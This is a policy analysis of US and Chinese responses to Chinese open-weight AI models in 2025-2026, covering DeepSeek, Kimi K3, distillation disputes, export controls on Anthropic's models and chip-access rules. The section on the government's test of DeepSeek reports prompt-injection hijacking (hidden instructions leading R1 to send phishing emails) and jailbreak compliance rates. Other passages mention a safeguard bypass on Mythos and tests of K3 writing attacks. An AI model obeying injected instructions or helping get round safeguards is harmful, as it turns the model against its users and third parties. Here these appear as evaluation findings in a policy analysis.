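Members of the US Congress proposed more restrictions on Chinese AI than they passed. On 29 January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. It could have made it a crime for Americans to download R1, but it never came to a vote. A House bill in February would have banned DeepSeek on federal devices, and another in June would have kept Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean AI out of federal agencies. Neither became law in 2025, although the December defence act adopted a similar approach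 for the Pentagon.

### The app and the weights

DeepSeek's app sent users' questions to servers in China, where the authorities could demand access to them, but people who ran R1 on their own computers sent DeepSeek nothing. Data-protection regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany therefore acted against the service and did not try to stop people from downloading the model.

Microsoft also distinguished between DeepSeek's app and its model. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that employees could not use the app because of the risks of data reaching China and of Chinese propaganda. By then, Microsoft and Amazon were already offering the model, R1, on their own cloud services. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer questions on topics that China censors, then published the altered weights.

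A model run locally may still have learned to repeat propaganda or write insecure code, and it may obey malicious instructions. These problems call for testing or retraining rather than a rule about where user data may go.

Governments restricted DeepSeek's centralised service and mostly tolerated the version people could copy. This counts against a simple version of the spread hypothesis, but the enforcement explanation predicts it. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution similarly said in GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?* that openness would make R1 much harder to restrict. Direct danger also explains part of the pattern, since the app created a privacy problem that local use avoids.

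Many governments did little, and some wanted to use the model. Britain did not ban the app. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 30 January that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's models so that users' data stayed in the country. India was willing to do this despite its disputes with Beijing and its 2020 ban on TikTok, although its finance ministry had just told its own staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In China, local governments installed R1 for office work, and Pajot reports that it soon appeared in WeChat and in Baidu's and Huawei's products. A free model may have looked more like an opportunity than a threat to countries without a leading AI company.

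Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* suggests that private users liked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because they were free, adaptable, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many uses, even if other models performed better.

### The House committee and the H20

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its members concluded that DeepSeek:

- sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US government links to the Chinese military;
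- altered or suppressed answers to suit the Communist Party, in 85% of the responses on politically sensitive topics;
- had very probably used unlawful distillation to copy American models;
- appeared to run on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, including types that the United States restricted.

The committee recommended stricter chip controls and better enforcement.

The evidence for these claims varied in quality. Independent security researchers had also found data flows to China, and anyone could check the censorship by asking the model about Tiananmen Square. The distillation charge relied partly on OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek, and outsiders could not check all of OpenAI's information. The chip count came from outside estimates and included types that China had been able to buy legally. The committee also treated the app and the model largely as one threat, although its first finding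 did not apply to people who ran the weights themselves.

That same week, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Chinese demand for the chip had grown as companies installed DeepSeek's models, according to a Reuters report that Pajot cites. This is some of the better evidence that R1's spread led Washington to deny China chips, because wider use of the model required more chips, and Washington could still block their sale. But officials had worried about the H20 before R1, and the restriction would have slowed closed Chinese models too.

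It was also short-lived. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the sales revenue. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. Some officials argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, these deals are hard to reconcile with the view that denying China computing power had become an overriding security goal.

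### Imitation and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration responded publicly to Chinese open models mainly by encouraging American ones. Its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, described open-weight models as valuable to start-ups, researchers, and companies or governments that cannot send sensitive data to a model's developer. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and promised to help researchers and small companies get computing power. This is step 1 on the response scale.

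The plan also gave a strategic reason for openness. Open models could become global standards in business and research, so the administration wanted leading ones "founded on American values". This is the version of the power explanation in which spread matters because of who gains from it. Washington wanted people everywhere to copy American models, so it evidently did not think widespread copying was bad in itself. Two weeks after the plan came out, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, although it had announced the project months before the plan.

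### The government's test of DeepSeek

The plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, to examine Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI staff downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on their own servers instead of testing the models through DeepSeek's app.

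Across 19 sets of tests, the Chinese models generally did worse:

- **Ability.** The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost.** GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 of the tests.
- **Hijacking.** CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that the models handled while carrying out tasks. The updated R1 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow them, for example by sending phishing emails.
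- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, and presented this growth as part of the risk. This is fairly direct evidence that American officials worried about the models' spread, though it doesn't show that they would have worried about the same growth for a French model.

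Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes models with their refusals removed, objected that CAISI had found no backdoor and no sign that downloaded weights sent data to China. He had an obvious interest in defending open models, but the distinction between a malicious model and a vulnerable one matters. A model that is easy to mislead is unsafe for some jobs even if nobody designed it to harm its users.

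The comparison had other weaknesses. Only one of the four American models was open-weight, so some differences between Chinese and American models may be differences between open and closed ones. The cost figures relied on the prices companies charge for access, which may differ greatly from the cost of running a model on one's own hardware. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous, but CAISI had tested no foreign models except DeepSeek's, so it could not tell whether a problem was common to cheap open models or specific to Chinese ones.

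The finding on hijacking seems the most useful, because the harm can occur even when a well-meaning user runs the model locally. It would justify keeping R1 away from sensitive tasks but would not by itself justify banning every download, especially since retraining might reduce the problem.

### Measures that officials drafted and dropped

Some administration officials wanted to go further. Besides the proposed Entity List additions and the order on hosting, Axios reported two other plans from 2025. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory about the dangers of Chinese AI labs. In the summer, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its technology supply chain powers, which let it restrict foreign technology in the American market, against Chinese open-source models. Justin Sherman of Global Cyber Strategies had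 told GZERO Media soon after R1's release that these powers could apply to DeepSeek.

The advisory would have been step 1, although officials may have hoped it would scare companies away from the models. The hosting order and the supply-chain rules would have reached step 3. All the plans would have affected the weights more directly than the data-protection cases abroad did, so at least some American officials wanted to limit the weights themselves.

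Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of them. Axios names only one person on that side, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI. One of its unnamed sources said that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. If so, companies that would have gained from a ban were asking for one, though the security officials had their own reasons.

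Because the administration dropped some plans, the measures it published in 2025 understate how close it came to a harsher response. Those measures promoted open models, although members of the administration disagreed about Chinese ones all year. The administration did not add DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, and it again decided against doing so in 2026.

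## American measures against Chinese and American models in 2026

In 2025 American officials drafted limits on Chinese models and then dropped them. In 2026 they went further. The two strictest measures they adopted restricted foreigners' use of closed American models and Chinese companies' use of American chips, but neither stopped anyone from downloading a Chinese model.

The table lists the main measures, beginning with a relaxation in January. "Adopted" means the government issued the measure, "threatened" means an official raised it in public, and "reported" means only unnamed sources have described it.

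| Date | Measure | Status | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Case-by-case review of licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, instead of a presumption of refusal | Adopted | Relaxes 4 |
| 23 April | White House memo on distillation | Adopted | 1 |
| 12 June | Licence needed before foreigners could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Adopted, withdrawn on 30 June | Between 3 and 4 |
| 17 June | Adding DeepSeek and over 100 other firms to the Entity List | Reported to be on hold | Would be 4 |
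| 21 July | Sanctions on Chinese developers for distillation | Threatened | Would be 4 |
| Early August | Voluntary testing of advanced closed models, with open ones exempt | Adopted, text unpublished | 0 for open models |
| 15 November | BIS rule on remote computing | Adopted | 4 |
| 18 November | Making companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Reported to be under discussion | Would be 1 |

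### The April memo on distillation

In February, according to Defense One (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), responded with a memo accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (quoted in Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). He promised to share information with American developers, help them build defences and "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable.

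The memo was not binding and named no company. But the next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Next Web notes that President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping three weeks later, which may help explain why the memo was mild.

Kratsios gave a commercial reason and a safety reason, ASIS International reports. Distillers could sell products that seemed to match American ones on some tests at a fraction of the cost, and they could strip out security features. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints, so commercial interests could clearly have motivated it. But if the accusations are true, the companies have a real grievance, which would be the same if the Chinese models were closed.

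Openness may still make distillation more worrying. An analysis cited by Just Security argues that when one Chinese laboratory publishes its weights and methods, others can pick up abilities that the first took from American models. Sanctions on the first laboratory would not easily reach the others. This gives Washington a plausible reason to fear the spread of these abilities in itself. The Just Security article favours sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any Chinese developer depends on distillation.

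The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose whether to freeze their property. The author likes this discretion because the president could offer not to freeze it if the companies stopped. Such a threat would be coercion rather than denial.

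### The June order against Anthropic

In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers. Days later he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

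Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that Lutnick's stated reason for the export controls was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this could have let users direct the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

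Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the code. Harvard Law Review described it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets a reply. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

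Security specialists, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, called the ban "dangerous" because it deprived defenders of the models, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). At the G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that relied on them.

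On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable, ending a standoff that had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with extra safeguards. Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

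The response scale was built for reactions to foreign successes, so this order doesn't fit it neatly. Much like denial, the order withheld a finished product from foreigners, but in practice it also stopped Americans from using the product. It was Washington's harshest action against any particular model in 2026. The models it covered were closed and American, so neither ease of copying nor the developer's nationality can explain its severity.

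Direct danger better explains the order, which followed a specific warning about hacking, and Fable came back with more protection. The order was also easy to enforce because it required only one letter to one company.

But Anthropic was a special case, because the administration had been fighting it in court since the spring over its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. That hostility may have made officials quicker to act. Still, a second American developer released its new models to only a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

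### The DeepSeek listing on hold

On 17 June, five days after Lutnick's letter, Reuters reported that a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the report, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, the administration had not added them because it wanted to avoid more tension with Beijing.

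The security case, as officials described it, seemed serious. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. Even if the administration believed this, it thought the drawbacks of listing the company were too great.

In the same month, Washington cut the whole world off from the American company Anthropic's models and took no action against DeepSeek. This is most likely because China could retaliate, as it had shown with rare-earth magnets in 2025, while Anthropic could do little except go to court. The ability to retaliate also protects states with nuclear weapons, and it may affect how states respond to an AI model more than any feature of the model does.

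### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Fable's return. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model to date. DeepSeek V4 had 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens for K3. The Decoder put the cost of a typical task at about $0.94, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3 was therefore cheaper than some American models, but not by the huge margin people had come to expect from Chinese ones. Its promised weights were probably as much of a commercial threat as its price, because they would let other companies host the model and compete on price.

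Moonshot had conceded that two American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, were better than K3, but K3 soon topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of both. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early results might overstate K3's reliability in real work, but investors sold American technology shares anyway.

The joint British and American test measured only hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write attacks. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The leading models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

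The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven.

K3 was well behind the frontier on these figures, but a government worried about open weights should compare it with the models people could already download. Before K3, the best open-weight model at hacking was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on the same network. On the browser test, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's release therefore raised the level of hacking ability available to anyone without a provider watching, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

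The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. Their simulated network had no defenders, and they ran only a few tests. Still, the danger probably justified some concern about the weights, though it was much smaller than the danger that had led to the order against Anthropic.

### The July accusations

The push for limits on Chinese models resumed partly because Krishnan, who had resisted such limits in 2025, had left the White House. Axios reported that security hawks had become more vocal. One of its sources expected procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American users rather than an outright ban.

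On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them" (Quartz, 2026). The next day Kratsios wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The White House also alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips (Semafor, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026).

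The dates raise some doubt about how much Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released it only days before the June order, and it was then unavailable until 1 July. Moonshot had a few days in June and about two weeks in July to collect Fable's answers. That may have been enough to improve a nearly finished model, but K3's basic abilities must have come from months of earlier training. Moonshot denied the charge and credited changes to K3's design.

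China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a similar attempt. These later claims make it more likely that Moonshot distils American models, but they come from its competitors and do not show how K3 was made.

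In public, officials objected to how Moonshot had allegedly built K3, not to its plan to publish the weights. Axios reported that Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation as vital to open innovation. The complaint predated K3, so he did not invent it in response to the model. But some officials were already pushing for limits before he accused Moonshot, and distillation may have been the easiest argument to make in an administration that officially supported open models.

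### The letters from industry

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot released the weights, a group of technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Meta. The signatories argued that open models let small organisations use advanced AI cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also asked the government not to respond to unlawful copying by some parties by restricting distillation in general.

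The signatories never mentioned China or Kimi, which made the letter easier to sign but left unclear whether they were defending all open models or only American ones. Many had obvious interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal work.

OpenAI signed late, after its co-founder Greg Brockman had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" but had not directly opposed a ban, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI's signature is weak evidence against his accusation, because a company risks little by publicly opposing a ban that already looks unlikely.

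Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, it said in a statement that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States and that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

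On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a separate letter asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is a different issue from who may download a finished model.

### Who gains from an open model that can hack?

In their July letter, the companies admitted that nobody can recall published weights, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as good. Hugging Face's reliance on GLM 5.2 after a break-in at the company that month supports their argument.

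But attackers can use the same model, and the loose restrictions that helped Hugging Face would be just as useful to them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 will help write attacks even with its safeguards in place.

Washington's arrangement for Mythos is a compromise that gives approved institutions a powerful closed model for defence and excludes everyone else. This should favour defenders more than open release does, if the government and the company approve the right people quickly. But a company dealing with an intrusion can't wait weeks for approval, and the June order showed that access to a closed model can disappear overnight. Smaller and foreign organisations would probably be the last to get access.

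The best policy depends partly on how far ahead the closed models are. Giving them to trusted defenders should help a great deal if they are much better than anything attackers can download, but restricting them achieves little if the gap is small. K3 narrowed the gap with the best closed models but, at least in hacking, did not close it.

### The August testing framework

At the start of August the White House completed a plan for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release. Companies could voluntarily submit closed models for review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the plan, that open models were exempt. The White House did not intend to publish the text, but Axios reported that nothing in it would restrict open models after their release.

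It would have worked poorly against K3 anyway, because Moonshot had little reason to seek Washington's approval. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution saw a different motive and thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, said the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies, which was probably not the intention.

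The exemption also covered American open models, so it helps test the spread hypothesis. Washington could have asked Meta or OpenAI to submit an open model before releasing it, when testing would do the most good. Instead, it asked for tests only of closed models, which are harder to copy. The hypothesis predicts the opposite. However, the best closed models were also better at hacking, so an administration that cared mainly about direct danger might have made the same choice.

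### The November rule on remote computing

BIS had advised that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, so Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. Its rule of 15 November, which took effect four days later, was meant to close this gap.

The rule applies to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to foreign companies they own. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give such companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power BIS adopted in 2023. The centre's owner also needs permission if it starts giving such companies that much processing performance after the chips arrive.

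An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 of these chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for running K3, so 750 could run about eleven copies. Training needs far more. DeepSeek's training run for V3 would have taken 750 similar chips about five months:

2,788,000 hours ÷ 750 chips ÷ 24 ≈ 155 days

K3 has about four times as many parameters as V3, so it probably needed much more computing power. BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which makes it hard to split one training run among several sites. Running separate copies of a finished model at unconnected sites seems easier, so the rule should hamper training new models more than using existing ones.

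The threshold is less than half the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export without a licence as a small order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the chips will be used, because BIS thought chips sent there were especially likely to be diverted. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose some access to American technology, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Washington is again pressuring third parties that might help its main rival, as it did with Toshiba in the 1980s.

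Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS confirmed in guidance on 1 December that the deadline is 17 February 2027, and said it would decide each case individually.

The rule exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which suggests that officials were not targeting Chinese business in general. It also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on closed model weights, according to National Law Review (2026). The enforcement explanation accounts for Washington dropping these controls while tightening those on chips better than the spread hypothesis does, although BIS had never enforced the weight controls.

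### Whether Kimi K3 led to the rule

The rule came four months after K3 and may have been Washington's response to it. Moonshot relies heavily on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips, so the rule hurts it more than some of its Chinese competitors. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of misusing such chips. Unusually, BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions.

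But officials and lawmakers had wanted a rule like this long before K3. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear power over rented computing, and BIS had supported the bill. It had not yet become law in June, when Mayer Brown cited it as a sign that BIS lacked this power. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January, it required exporters to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

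A scandal over chip diversion also came after K3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Officials can't have drafted such a detailed rule in a few days, but the scandal may have helped them get it approved.

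K3 may have done the same in the months before. WilmerHale takes the sentence about the Treasury as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule, and an impressive Chinese model would have strengthened the case for it. K3's influence is an inference, since no public document shows that it changed anyone's mind. The United States would probably have adopted some version of the rule without K3, though perhaps later. Even if K3 sped it up, the rule treats open and closed Chinese developers alike, so we can learn little from it about whether officials feared copying.

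### Possible delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. One source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its foreign computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, repeated both claims in early December.

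The rule doesn't easily explain Zhipu's delay in November. The rule had been in force for only a week, and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until February. Some operators may have cut them off early to be safe. But large models are often delayed, and a company has reason to blame Washington rather than its own engineers.

Moonshot's estimate is the worst case. BIS might grant some licences, and the company could switch to Chinese chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have already worked with Huawei to train models on its processors. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips could sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen at first, but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions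 over time. Huawei followed a similar path after 2020.

Chan also says that the rule and efforts to stop distillation affect different stages of training. Blocking access to American models' answers mainly affects the last stage, so it could soon slow minor updates. Losing computing power affects the long first stage, on which a new flagship model depends.

If these delays happen, they will slow the publication of new open models, even though no American rule forbids publishing them. Beijing might also slow publication, since it proposed export controls on some AI technology in October.

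### The proposal to make companies disclose Chinese models

Three days after BIS announced its rule, Reuters reported that the administration was considering a measure aimed more directly at the spread of Chinese models. The Treasury and OSTP had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models, according to the report, which NDTV carried as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer-service system uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

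The plan was meant to discourage the use of Chinese models through embarrassment, without a ban that would anger American businesses or Beijing. Two House committee chairmen had already begun a similar effort, writing to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (whose coding tool, Cursor, uses a model built on a version of Kimi) as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI.

Officials had reason to think that Chinese models were spreading quickly. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to try different models than most businesses are, so its figures may exaggerate the trend.

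The report is among the better evidence that the models' spread itself worried Washington, because the plan would respond to how many companies used them, not to a new capability or a theft. But the plan would cover only Chinese models, so a company that switched from Qwen to an American open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, would have nothing to disclose. Officials seem to have feared dependence on China and were apparently content for American models to spread just as widely.

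Disclosure might also embarrass the government. Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

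## China's move from promoting open weights to licensing them

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule on remote computing, the Chinese government proposed AI export controls of its own. Under the draft, developers would need a licence to send the weights of the largest Chinese models abroad. Before that, Chinese ministries had promoted open models for years.

### Why companies and ministries favoured open weights

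Foreign adoption was the most obvious benefit. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which cheap, downloadable models attract developers, who improve the models and so attract more developers. By March 2026, people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July, foreign cloud companies including Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks supported it from the first day, according to 智东西's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026).

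ChinaTalk (2026) argues that Chinese companies also earned trust by publishing their weights and designs, which meant giving up some revenue. They did not give up all of it, however. In *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, Xu (2026) reports that K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months.

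American chip controls gave Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights. In 2025 xAI trained Grok 4 with about 33 times as much computing power as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, according to estimates that Luong cites. A company short of chips can publish its weights and let customers and cloud providers supply the hardware to run them. Chinese developers can also build on each other's published methods instead of repeating expensive experiments. In June Washington in effect cut off Anthropic's customers, but no foreign government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

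The government's reasons were similar. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found three aims in Chinese policy documents: getting more people to build on Chinese software, shaping technical standards, and relying less on foreign technology. Luong adds that three Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. She leaves open whether China preferred openness or turned to it out of necessity. I suspect it was both, since a company with plenty of chips could have earned more by keeping its best model closed.

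### Did chip controls cause the turn to openness?

Jin and colleagues looked for an answer on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies developers make of someone else's project to use or change it. They compared the counts before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip making, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

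After these events, weekly forks (copies) of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers the study linked to China, and by 0.012 among those it linked to the United States. The difference was largest around events that restricted access to advanced chips. We would expect this if the controls made Chinese developers more interested in models they could run and adapt themselves.

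But the study had no data on where the developers were, so it assigned forks by time of day, counting hours 0 through 17 as China and later hours as the United States. GitHub normally records times in UTC. If the study used those times, its Chinese group includes forks made during the working day in India and Europe, and during the morning in New York. The Chinese period is also 18 hours long, while the American one is six. If forks arrived evenly around the clock and increased everywhere by the same percentage, the "Chinese" increase would be three times the American one. The measured increase was about twelve times as large, so the longer period can't explain the whole difference, but it makes the exact numbers hard to trust.

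Other events could also have affected the result. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, weeks after the last of the four events, and a popular Chinese model would have attracted Chinese developers with or without new controls. The study compares language-model projects with other software, which helps to rule out general changes in GitHub use as an explanation, but not a sudden rise in Chinese developers' interest in language models.

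Even a perfect count of forks would not show why Alibaba or Moonshot decided to publish. Chinese policy also favoured open source before the chip controls, as the five-year plan that began in 2021 made it part of national digital strategy. Jin and colleagues say only that American restrictions are "associated with" a more open Chinese ecosystem. The controls probably strengthened a policy that China already had.

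### What Announcement 48 would control

The October draft, Announcement 48 of the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies to China's list of exports that are banned or require a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

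The bans cover AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built for defence or core government work. The licensed items include some chip designs and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. For large models, a developer would need a licence to export the "core technology", which includes weights, source code and training methods, if the model meets any one of three tests:

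- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten for overall ability, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

The first number is the one Washington used in the AI Diffusion Rule. A Commerce Ministry website hosts a translation of that rule by the Chinese think tank CCID, dated May 2025, so Chinese officials had probably studied the rule. The second test matters more in China, according to ChinaTalk, because developers there often save computing power with designs that use only a small part of the model for each piece of text, so counting operations makes their models look weaker than they are.

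The ranking test could cover many more models. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A fairly weak model could qualify just because many people use it.

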